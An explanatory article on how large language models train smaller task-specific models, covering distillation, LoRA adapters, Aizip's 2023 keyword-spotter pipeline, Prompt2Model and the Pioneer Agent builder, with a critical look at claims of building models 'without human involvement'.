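# Using a large language model to build smaller task-specific models without human involvement, and what this means for safety

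## How a large model can train a small one

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions on almost any subject. A task-specific model does one job, such as labelling customer requests or spotting a spoken keyword. It can be thousands of times smaller, measured by its number of parameters, which are the values set during training. For most of the history of machine learning, people built task-specific models by hand. They collected and labelled examples, picked a type of model, trained it and tested the result. Large language models can now do a good part of that work by writing training examples, launching the training code and reading the scores.

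Developers sometimes say that a small model was built "without human involvement". The phrase covers very different arrangements, and judging it takes some knowledge of how one model trains another. Human involvement also matters for safety, because people may stop checking the steps they hand to a model.

### Why small models are worth building

The usual reason to train a small model is that it costs less to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at NVIDIA, counts a language model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user's requests quickly enough to be practical. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and that adapting it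 to a new task takes a few GPU-hours. Its main argument is that software that calls a language model tends to repeat the same few narrow requests, which leave most of a general model's abilities unused. The researchers concede one serious counter-argument, which is that a provider can share one large general model among many customers, while the hardware for a specialized model may sit idle and engineers must be paid to maintain it. They regard this question as open.

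Measurements from 2026 partly support both sides. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a comparison of general models on tool-use tasks, an open 26-billion-parameter model running on a Mac matched the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5, about 60%, at a fifteenth of the cost and two and a half times the speed. That model had no task-specific training, so specialisation does not explain the saving. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tested a specialised model that extracts terms from contracts. Processing 24 contracts as a batch cost $0.018 per document, against $0.149 to $0.258 for three leading general models. Processing them one at a time cost $0.147 per document, almost as much as the cheapest general model, which suggests that the worry about idle hardware is well founded. The specialised model was slower than the general models in both modes.

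Some jobs need a small model because large ones respond too slowly. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model chose each move in a video game in 31 milliseconds on a laptop processor, while large language models took between 646 milliseconds and 13.3 seconds. Human players of such games already lose accuracy at a delay of 100 milliseconds. Some buyers also want a model that runs without a network connection. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) estimates that a tuned model of 360 million parameters can extract one relation from a text in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, without sending any input off the machine.

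A small model trained for a task can do it better than a much larger model that is only prompted. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to read a user's request and name the software tools needed, out of a catalogue of 1,419. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set. On 2,124 test requests, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

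The size gap makes the small models' result look somewhat more impressive than it is. Maverick activates only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, dates from April 2025, and was only prompted, whereas the small models were trained on about 20,000 practice requests from the same collection. Buyers do face this choice between a trained specialist and an untrained generalist, but the result doesn't show that the 8-billion-parameter model is more capable in general. The small models mostly kept their advantage on other tool catalogues. They lost it on TaskBench, where Maverick scored 80.6% and the best small models 72.8%, though that test has only 103 requests.

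### Distillation with the teacher's probabilities

Maverick was also the teacher in that experiment, writing much of the text on which the small models trained. Training a smaller model, the student, to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term and the standard method, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

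"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" starts from the observation that a trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and that these small probabilities carry information. A classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. An ordinary label contains only the word "BMW", while the teacher's probabilities also show which things resemble each other.

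A classifier first produces one raw score, a logit, for each possible answer. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities q that add up to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher reads a customer's message and assigns the logits 4, 2 and 0 to the labels "billing", "refund" and "delivery". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the wrong labels now have enough probability to influence the student's training.

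Distillation runs through a set of examples in this way:

1. The teacher processes an example at a high temperature, and its softened probabilities become the targets.
2. The student processes the same example at the same temperature, and the training program measures how far its probabilities lie from the targets.
3. If the true label is available, the program also measures how far the student's ordinary probabilities, at temperature 1, lie from that label.
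4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to shrink both gaps, and moves on to the next example.

Once training ends, the student runs at temperature 1. The quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, is a weighted sum of the two gaps. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), a paper on detecting pedestrians, writes it as a soft loss plus λ times a hard loss. With a correction factor from Hinton and colleagues it becomes

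L = T² · H(p, q at temperature T) + λ · H(y, q at temperature 1)

Here p is the teacher's softened probabilities, q is the student's probabilities, and y is the true label, written as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a fixed a is smallest when b equals a. The weight λ sets how much the true labels count, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low λ. The factor T² compensates for high temperatures, which scale the soft part's gradient with respect to the student's logits by roughly 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels.

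The same example shows how the mixture differs from training on labels alone. Suppose the true label is "billing" and the student's logits for "billing", "refund" and "delivery" are 2, 0 and 1, so it wrongly ranks "delivery" above "refund". The true label raises the score for "billing" by 0.33 (in units of the learning step) and lowers "refund" by 0.09 and "delivery" by 0.24. The teacher's soft targets, after multiplication by T², raise "billing" by 0.35 and "refund" by 0.21 and lower "delivery" by 0.56, so only they correct the student's ranking of the two wrong answers.

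Matching a large model's probabilities can greatly reduce a small model's errors. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted one number to correct its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for pictures of other digits.

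### Distillation from text alone

This method needs access to the teacher's probabilities. A customer of a commercial model usually gets only text. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, work out what is left of the loss in that case. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Where the student would have seen the teacher's probability for every possible next token, it now sees a 1 for the token that the teacher happened to produce and a 0 for all others. Distillation then turns into supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of such training as

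maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For every input x and desired output y, training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of y, given x and the tokens before it. This loses much of the teacher's information about other plausible answers. In the customer example, a single sampled answer would usually be "billing", and only repeated sampling for the same message would show that "refund" comes up about 12 times in 100.

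The method can make up for its loss of detail with a larger volume of examples. These examples are synthetic data, meaning a model wrote them instead of someone collecting them from people or sensors. The teacher often writes the inputs as well as the answers. In Self-Instruct, a technique van Duijn and colleagues describe, people supply a small set of instructions, and a model repeatedly generates new tasks, inputs and answers from them.

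Programs then filter the outputs, removing near-duplicates, incoherent passages and answers in the wrong format. Wrong outputs are easy to find when a correct answer exists, as in mathematics, or when a computer can run the output, as in programming. For open-ended writing, another language model often judges which outputs to keep, and its judgments may be unreliable. The last step is to fine-tune the student on the remaining outputs.

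The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using two or three passes through 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these models beat the small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Several outside groups then did much the same, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They assembled mathematics and coding problems, added reasoning from R1 that had passed a check, and fine-tuned their own small models.

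The tool-selection study also used text alone, and its method explains how a student can outperform its teacher. The dataset listed the correct tools for each request. Zhou and colleagues gave Maverick this list and had it remove tools that nothing in the request pointed to, then split the request into steps with one tool each. Maverick also wrote a short justification for every decision, but the justifications for the plans had to come from a new call without the list, because reasoning written with the answers in view would have revealed them. An automatic check sent back any text that mentioned a tool outside the candidates. Maverick succeeded on only 10.1% of requests when it had to find the right tools itself in this workflow, but to write training data it only had to explain a choice already made.

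Fine-tuning on these roughly 58,000 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter student from 20.5% to 36.2%. Reinforcement learning, with rewards computed from the same lists of correct tools, then raised it to 41.5%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 35.7%. So the student outperformed its teacher largely because of the answer lists, and a project without such lists would probably see smaller gains.

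Synthetic data can pass on the teacher's factual mistakes unless a filter removes them, and its examples tend to be more alike than human writing. A student trained only on the teacher's text must continue from its own text once in use, and small errors can accumulate over a long task. The strongest teacher is also not always the best choice. "Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners" describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students sometimes learn more from the short reasoning of a weaker teacher than from the long, elaborate reasoning of a leading one.

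A less visible problem is that the student's test score can be too high. Developers measure a finished model on a held-out test set, which consists of examples they have kept out of training. But the teacher may have read public test questions during its own training, and it may reproduce or closely paraphrase them when it writes new examples. The student is then trained on test questions or answers, a fault known as contamination, which inflates its score. This can happen unintentionally, even if developers search the training data for identical wording, because that search misses paraphrases.

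### The LoRA adapter

Standard fine-tuning changes every parameter, so it produces a full-sized copy of the model for each task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues, then at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Let W be such a matrix, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and replaces it in the calculation with

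W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. A squeezes the k incoming numbers down to r, and B expands those r numbers to d outgoing ones. At the start B contains only zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes A and B and nothing else. (In practice a fixed constant scales the product.)

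*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters LoRA trains per matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 parameters, or one for every 256 in the original matrix.

The additions for all the chosen matrices make up a LoRA adapter. A developer can merge the adapter into the model, which adds no delay when the model runs, or keep it as a separate file and swap it for another when the task changes. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Their adapter took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred task-specific models built on one GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. These savings also make it practical to try many versions and keep the best, which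 suits an automated process.

Researchers still disagree about whether an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found equal or better quality on the models they tried. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from the software company Hugging Face, reports research at Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Two models with equal scores on the target task may therefore behave differently on other tasks.

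### The builder and the six decisions

A builder is a large language model that runs the training process, which means picking the data, writing and launching the training code, and reading the results. It need not also be the teacher. In the tool-selection study, Maverick was a teacher, but there was no builder because people ran the process. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose builder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches over settings that include which teacher to use, if any. The safety concern with a builder is how it behaves while it controls the training, whereas with a teacher it is what its outputs pass on to the student.

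Making a task-specific model involves six decisions. The table sets them beside the choices in the tool-selection study.

| Decision | What it settles | In the study by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model is for | People chose tool selection |
| Data | Which examples to collect, write and discard | People chose the dataset and designed the filters; Maverick did much of the filtering and wrote the plans and reasoning |
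| Measure of success | Which test and which score count | People chose the exact match of tool sets; Maverick had helped to prune the sets |
| Base model | Which existing model to start from | People chose Qwen3 in three sizes |
| Running the training | Settings, hardware, when to stop | People set these and used standard software |
| Approving release | Whether anyone may use the result | People kept the models unreleased and regarded them as unvalidated for consequential actions |

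Strictly, a base model has learned to predict text but has not had post-training, the further training that turns it into a useful assistant or a specialist. In practice, many projects start from a model that already follows instructions, and the decision is the same.

The choice of success measure matters more than it may seem. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters that fills in several fields of an evaluation form. On the field for the overall verdict, it scored 90.6% by answering "Pass" in all 53 test cases, so the result did not show that it could recognise a failure. A builder told to maximise accuracy might well have accepted this model. On another field, where the developers had added 20 synthetic examples of the hard distinctions, the model made no errors.

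*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) sorted the automated machine-learning tools of its day into seven levels, according to which steps each tool performed. The tools commonly automated training and tuning, but none reached the top level, which also requires formulating the task and recommending what to do with the results. Even the ideal of "autonomous machine learning" in *AutonoML* (2020) left people to set up the task and provide expert knowledge.

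"Without human involvement" can therefore mean that a machine makes anywhere from one to all six of the decisions. Examples range from a 2023 demonstration by the company Aizip to the agents of 2026, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Each decision can also be partly automated. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) distinguishes five degrees, from a person doing everything to a system that decides and acts without a person. A builder that proposes a base model and waits for approval is in the middle of that scale. One that picks the model itself, starts training and sends progress reports is a step more automated, though a person can still intervene if somebody reads the reports.

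## Aizip's 2023 demonstration

In December 2023 Aizip, a Silicon Valley start-up, announced a system that could make a small model from start to finish, generating the training data, designing the network and testing the result. Aizip calls the system Aizipline and worked on it with researchers at UC Davis, MIT, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. Yubei Chen, a UC Davis professor and Aizip's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in Fox News' *AI gives birth to AI* that it could design a model "without human intervention in the process". Aizip's chief scientist, Brian Cheung, also works at MIT, so the academic partners were not all independent of the company.

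Aizip had a commercial reason to automate. According to Renesas, a chip maker that works with Aizip, the company was founded in 2020 and makes models that process sound, images, sensor readings and language on small devices. *Artificial intelligence can now create AI on its own* (Shavit, 2023) reported that, by the time of the announcement, Aizip had developed and tested tens of thousands of models and delivered hundreds of them to customers. In a later podcast interview, Chen said the company had thirty-odd full-time employees (EDGE AI POD, *How AI Zip Is Shrinking Models for a Device-First Future*). A firm of that size would struggle to build a new model by hand for every customer and every chip.

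### Models that fit on a ten-cent chip

The company's most detailed example was keyword spotting. A keyword spotter listens only for a few fixed words, such as "Alexa" or "volume up". It has to stay on all the time using very little power, so it often runs on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that may have only tens of kilobytes of memory.

*Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data* (Lin, Kilgour and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design from Google. The system first turns sound into 32 numbers every 10 milliseconds, which record how much energy the sound has at different pitches. A network of around 400,000 parameters takes in about two seconds of these numbers and gives each keyword a score. A device usually reacts when a score passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, the device will react to words not meant for it (false accepts), and if it is high, the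 device will miss real commands (false rejects).

Keyword spotters can be much smaller than this. In *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025), a network with 14,400 parameters reached an F1 score, which combines missed keywords and false alarms, of up to 92.4%. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 14 kilobytes. The 8-billion-parameter model in the tool-selection study is more than half a million times larger. The keyword-spotting experiments also showed that a keyword spotter's practicality depends on the chip and how the software turns sound into numbers, as well as on accuracy.

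Such models need very little power. *A 7.5-μW 35-Keyword End-to-End Keyword Spotting System* describes a chip that recognises 35 keywords using 7.5 millionths of a watt. A coin battery holding 0.6 watt-hours could in principle power it for about nine years. Shavit reported that Aizip's keyword spotters could run on hardware costing as little as $0.10. That price is plausible for models of this size, but it is not a measure of how well they recognise words.

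### How the pipeline makes a keyword spotter

To build a keyword spotter by hand, engineers recruit speakers, record them saying each word and label the clips. Aizip used generative models to synthesise the clips instead. Boltzmann Li, Aizip's principal machine learning architect, said that they varied in speaker, acoustic environment and noise. Synthesis also removes the need for most of the labelling, because the intended word, such as "play", is known before the clip is generated. The synthesiser is the teacher in the sense that its output is used as training data, but the student learns to identify the word rather than to reproduce speech.

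Aizip then used neural architecture search to design the network. In this technique, a program tries many designs and keeps the ones that do best on some combination of accuracy, size and speed. People normally decide beforehand which designs the program can try and how to score them. In a partner listing on chip maker Lattice's website, Aizip also names quantization-aware training, which prepares a network to have its parameters rounded to fewer bits, and compilation, which turns the finished network into code for a particular chip.

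Chen said on the podcast that the company had built automatic deployment for several families of processors, including Arm's and Qualcomm's. He said that fitting software to hardware was still a challenge, because a team may develop a network and only then discover that it won't run on the intended chip.

It is unclear what part a large language model played. Chen told Fox News that "the largest model" can help to design smaller ones, and the article compared the large models to those behind ChatGPT. But the process Li described doesn't require a general-purpose language model, since a speech synthesiser can make the clips and a search program can pick the network. No public account describes a builder in charge of the training. From what Aizip has disclosed, Aizipline looks more like a fixed sequence of programs that people designed.

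### How much people still did

Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Chen described to Fox News a process "without human intervention". *New Model May Change Artificial Intelligence for Good*, published by his university, UC Davis, described "minimal human intervention" and quoted him as saying that the goal "is not to remove the human element" but to make the work less laborious. According to Shavit, some applications still required people, and complete automation remained the company's ultimate goal.

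These statements are compatible if they refer to different things. Chen's strongest claim was about a first proof of concept, in which "one type of model" went from data generation to deployment and testing automatically. The weaker statements seem to be about Aizip's work as a whole. It isn't certain which type of model Chen meant. Shavit presented keyword spotting as the fully automated case, but Chen and Aizip's chief executive, Yan Sun, showed Fox News an activity tracker that analyses motion, on a chip smaller than a dime. UC Davis published a picture of a similar sensor and wrote that other AI models had designed its model. There may have been two automated cases, or the coverage may have mixed the proof of concept with other products.

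Some of the press went well beyond what Chen had claimed. Fox News said in a headline that the technology could "replicate without humans", and Tom's Guide's *AI breakthrough could let your next running shoes learn and adapt* described AI tools that build other versions of themselves. A keyword spotter can recognise a few words but cannot generate data or train anything, so it is not another version of the system that made it. Sun called the work a first step towards "self-evolving AI", but that was a hope for later systems.

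### The missing measurements

There seems to be no public technical paper on Aizipline, nor any public figures for accuracy or model size or comparison with a hand-built model. Fox News mentioned "research published Friday" and Tom's Guide referred to a research paper, but the only passages Tom's Guide quoted as coming from the paper are product ideas, such as a coffee maker that recognises its owner and a fridge that writes shopping lists. Shavit reported that the pipeline's efficiency had risen more than tenfold in two years, but didn't explain how Aizip measured efficiency.

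The demonstration therefore cannot show how well an automatically built keyword spotter works, or how much accuracy, if any, a company loses by leaving out the engineers. Outsiders also can't tell how many attempts failed, or whether someone repaired the pipeline between runs.

Experiments by other groups give some idea of what synthetic speech could achieve. Lin and colleagues generated 3,220 clips of 92 artificial voices each speaking 35 words. They used the clips to train models, which they tested on recordings of real people.

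| Training data | Whole network trained from scratch | Small network on top of a pre-trained one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,220 synthetic clips | 56.7% | 92.6% |
| 3,220 real clips | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| About 80,000 real clips | 97.4% | 97.7% |

Synthetic speech alone was thus a poor substitute for real speech unless the network built on one already trained to process speech. That earlier network had learned from about 200 million YouTube clips, half of which contained its target keywords, so the 92.6% result still depended on a great deal of human speech. Lin and colleagues also added noise and room echo to the synthetic clips but saw no significant improvement. Replacing about half of the synthetic clips with real ones closed almost 90% of the remaining gap.

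Speech synthesis has improved since then, and later results look far better. Gan and Li (*SynTTS-Commands*, 2025) generated 384,621 clips of 48 English and Chinese commands, imitating the voices of about 8,100 real speakers. A network with about 30,000 parameters recognised 99.5% of the English test clips and 97.2% of the Chinese ones. One with about 4,200 parameters recognised 93.2% and 80.1%.

Gan and Li's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that synthetic speech can replace human recordings, because the test clips were synthetic too. The model wasn't tested on voices it had trained on, but the same synthesiser produced both sets. The test also left out background noise and words that are not commands, as Gan and Li acknowledge. It is impossible to tell how much of the gain over the 2020 results comes from better synthesis and how much from an easier test.

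Their method also included a human step. A speech recognition program transcribed every clip, and people inspected those whose transcript matched the intended command by less than 60%. They found silent files, missing words and garbled speech. A pipeline with no human step will train the small model on some clips with the wrong label unless it has an automatic substitute for this inspection, and Aizip has not described such a substitute.

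A language model can help by choosing what the synthesiser says. In *LLM-Synth4KWS*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that keyword spotters that let users pick their own keyword confuse words with the same vowel, such as "blue" and "glue". Their training method teaches the model to tell eight words apart at a time, but similar-sounding words rarely appear together when a program draws the eight at random from 38,000 phrases. So the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, for 100 simple words for each of 20 English vowels, and had a synthesiser speak every word 100 times. They filled half of the training batches with synthesised words that share a vowel and the other half with real speech.

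On real recordings, the 420-kilobyte model improved modestly. Zhu and colleagues combined its false accepts and false rejects over all thresholds into one error score, which fell from 0.490% to 0.472% overall and from 0.915% to 0.812% among words with similar vowels. The score got worse for the group containing "three" and "tree", possibly because the synthesiser pronounced the two almost identically. On another dataset, the model improved only on clips of about one second, the length it had trained on.

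The model also did slightly worse when the threshold was high enough to keep false accepts below 1%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on artificial voices made it less confident about real ones. This weakness matters because even a 1% false-accept rate would set off a device 36 times an hour if it heard one irrelevant word per second.

A fair test of Aizipline would give the pipeline and a team of engineers the same keywords and the same chip, then compare the two models on recordings of real people, with noise and irrelevant words. The testers would also log every human intervention. Much of the material was already available in 2023. Google's Speech Commands dataset, which both Google teams used to measure their models, dates from 2018 and contains tens of thousands of real recordings.

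### Who made the six decisions

Without a technical paper, only some of the six decisions can be assigned with confidence. The table takes keyword spotting as the case.

| Decision | Who seems to have made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | People | Aizip chose keyword spotting; no account credits the system with choosing tasks |
| Data | Mostly software | Generative models synthesised the clips; people probably set the kinds of variation |
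| Measure of success | Unknown, probably people | Aizip mentions automatic testing but not the test or the passing score |
| Base model | Software, within limits | Architecture search designed the network; people normally set the range of designs |
| Running the training | Software | Chen's claim of automation from data generation to deployment covers this |
| Approving release | Unknown, probably people | Deployment here means putting the model on a chip |

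The entry for the base model needs a qualification. UC Davis wrote that the technology can build networks "from the ground up", in which case it doesn't start from an existing model. But Shavit lists transfer learning, which starts from an existing model, among Aizip's techniques. Lin and colleagues' results show how much transfer learning can help when the training speech is synthetic.

If Chen's description is right, the notable advance was automating the preparation of training data. Many of the tools that Karmaker and colleagues surveyed in 2020 could already train and tune a model automatically, but somebody had to supply the examples. UC Davis wrote that Aizip's models work together to "find, generate and label data", which would remove some of the most tedious work in building a small model.

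The claim of full automation is weakest when it comes to measuring success. Chen said the company was still grappling with how to "define and ensure real-world robustness", among other questions. Software can run a test automatically, but a passing score gives developers little reason to trust the model if they have not settled what the test should measure. A keyword spotter that passes on synthetic voices may still fail for a person with an unfamiliar accent in a noisy kitchen.

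The consequences of such a failure also depend on the product. Fox News listed hearing aids and oil pipeline monitoring among the possible uses, where a missed warning could do far more harm than a missed "volume up" command. None of the accounts explains who would check a model before it went into such a device, or what evidence that person would see.

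## Pioneer Agent: from a written task description to a trained model

Four months before Aizip's announcement, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Tsinghua University published *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao et al., 2023), a system with a similar aim for language tasks, and released its code and test results. It trains a small model from the kind of prompt people write for a chatbot, an instruction with perhaps a few examples. Pioneer Agent, which the company Fastino Labs presented in April 2026, starts from a similar description but uses a large language model to direct the process.

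### Prompt2Model's fixed steps

Prompt2Model goes through the same steps for every task:

1. It searches Hugging Face's public collection for datasets that suit the instruction and shows the user the 25 best matches. The user picks one, or none, and marks which columns hold the input and the desired output.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo writes additional examples. Where it has given several answers to the same input, the program keeps the most frequent one.
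3. The program looks for a model to train, ranking candidates by how well their descriptions fit the task and how often people have downloaded them. It skips models larger than 3 gigabytes.
4. It trains the chosen model on both sets of examples for about an hour, with the same settings for every task, and tests it on examples it has held back.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the resulting models with GPT-3.5 Turbo on three public benchmarks. A student with 250 million parameters answered 61.5% of questions about a text passage exactly right, against 42.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same prompt. A student of the same size scored 55.2 at rewriting dates and times in a standard form, against 30.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the student scored only 13.1 at turning Japanese requests into Python code, against 37.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper reports an average improvement of 20%, but this is the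 mean of relative changes of +46%, +80% and −65%.

For the passage questions, training on about $5 worth of generated examples plus a free dataset gave almost the same score as training on 3,000 examples that people had labelled for the purpose, which would have cost about $540. The automatic mixture, however, contained twice as many examples.

The Japanese result shows the weakness of a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written repetitive requests, and 45 of the 5,000 were rewordings of a request for the largest number in a list. The models that the search found could handle either several languages or programming, but not both. The score was higher when the researchers switched off the model search (15.8) or the dataset search (16.6). Prompt2Model trains only once, so it could not examine the data and try again after a low score.

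### How the builder searches

Pioneer Agent can make repeated attempts at training a model. It uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build the models, working in an isolated container with a command line, web search and functions that launch training runs. Claude has up to 24 hours and 1,500 turns, and it can delegate parts of the work to other copies of itself. It also keeps a log of its datasets and scores, which it can reread after the system compresses the older parts of its context.

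Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Fastino, which has a commercial interest in the results. The company sells training and hosting for small models under the name Pioneer, and one of the model families in the experiments, GLiNER2, is its own.

In what Fastino calls cold-start mode, the builder receives only a task description, such as "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge". It looks up published results and downloads data, or has a teacher write examples if no dataset exists. Before any training, it sets aside a held-out test set. Atreja and colleagues describe what follows as a search over training pipelines

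π = (D, H, S)

D is the dataset. H is the settings, among them the base model, the LoRA rank, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. S is the learning strategy, which covers whether the student trains on bare answers or on step-by-step reasoning, and which teacher writes that reasoning. The scoring function f(π) is the score on the held-out set after the builder has actually trained a model with pipeline π. The builder looks for the pipeline with the highest score:

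π* = arg max f(π)

No formula gives f in advance. Every value costs a training run, which takes two to five minutes for GLiNER2 and 10 to 30 minutes for the larger students, so the builder has to choose its attempts with some care. For one of the runs, it used a selection rule from game-playing programs. Each attempt v becomes a point in a graph, connected to the attempt it grew out of, and receives the value

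UCT(v) = f̄(v) + c · √(ln N / n)

Here f̄(v) is the average score of the attempts descended from v, N is the total number of attempts so far, n is the number of times the search has visited v, and c sets how much the search favours attempts it has rarely visited. The builder extends the attempt with the highest value.

Suppose there have been ten attempts. The builder has visited one line of work six times, with an average score of 68%, and another once, with a score of 61%. If c is 0.1, the values are 0.68 + 0.06 = 0.74 and 0.61 + 0.15 = 0.76, so the builder continues with the line it has visited once. If c is 0.02, the values are 0.69 and 0.64, so it returns to the line with the higher average. Pioneer Agent lowers c as the search goes on. When a line stops improving, the builder can make a more radical change to it or merge the best attempts from different lines.

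The procedure is less exact than the mathematics makes it look. Claude sets c by its own judgement, so the search cannot be reproduced exactly, as Atreja and colleagues acknowledge. In seven of the eight cold-start runs, the builder did not use the graph. Instead, it examined the errors of its latest model, changed something and trained again.

### The composition of the training data

About 65% of a cold-start dataset is correct examples and 35% is hard negatives, inputs that seem to belong under one answer but belong under another. When sorting a company's customer messages, "Please return the money for my last order" might be a correct example for "refund". A hard negative could be "Why did you take the money for my last order twice?", which belongs under "billing". The builder is supposed to supply both a correct example and a hard negative for every difficult case. No label may be more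 than three times as common as another. The datasets are small, typically 100 to 200 examples for classification and 500 to 3,000 for writing tasks.

Fixed rules also govern what the builder changes. If the score is below 80%, it rebuilds the data. Between 80% and 95%, it adjusts only the settings. Above 95%, it adds two or three examples for each remaining kind of error. If a change lowers the score, the builder goes back to the previous version. It normally stops at 96%, but it may lower this target if it decides that more training can't fix the remaining errors.

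Part of the expertise came from the people at Fastino who wrote these rules. Atreja and colleagues report that the agent discovered the value of step-by-step reasoning from its scores alone, without instructions to use any technique. But their data rules include having a teacher model write such reasoning for text-generating tasks. The agent may still have worked out when reasoning helps and whose reasoning works best.

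### Eleven attempts at ARC-Challenge

In the run that used the graph search, Pioneer Agent trained Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta base model with 3 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had not previously been trained to follow instructions.

| Attempt | What the builder changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 5.3% |
| 1 | Trained on questions with their answers | 48.1% |
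| 2 | Used more data | 61.3% |
| 3 | Added step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4.1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | Took the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead | 68.9% |
| 6 | Combined R1's reasoning with extra questions from a validation set | 72.6% |
| 7–11 | Tried more data, a higher LoRA rank and a lower learning rate | 68.7–72.4% |

Atreja and colleagues do not report a separate score for the fourth attempt. They state that the builder's test questions never entered the training data, so the extra questions in the sixth attempt presumably came from the benchmark's own validation set.

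The paper's diagram of the run labels the whole rise from 5.3% to 61.3% as format learning. That rise is 56.0 of the 67.3 points gained, or about five sixths. The appendix uses the term only for the first attempt, which accounts for 42.8 points, or a little under two thirds of the gain. By either count, most of the improvement came before the student saw any step-by-step reasoning.

The low starting score explains why. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. The untrained model did far worse because it didn't choose an option and often continued the text with a new question. Its 5.3% is therefore a very poor measure of how much science it knew. The early training taught it to reply with a letter, so knowledge it already had could begin to raise its score. Some of the rise may also reflect better answers, but the scores cannot separate the two effects.

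A gain measured from a base model therefore depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. The run ended about 48 points above random guessing, and it gained 11 points after the format-learning phase. A better comparison would show the base model a few solved questions first, or use the version of Llama 3.2-3B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The paper includes neither for this task. It includes a run on the same benchmark with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that already followed instructions. That model's score started at 91.7%, fell to 87.8% after the first attempt, and then rose to 93.3%.

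### The other cold-start runs

| Task | Student | Before | After | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Llama 3.2-3B | 5.3% | 72.6% | 11 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 93.3% | 13 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3.2-3B | about 8% | 43.7% | 10 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Llama 3.2-3B | about 0% | 48.6% | 9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 92.7% | 4 |
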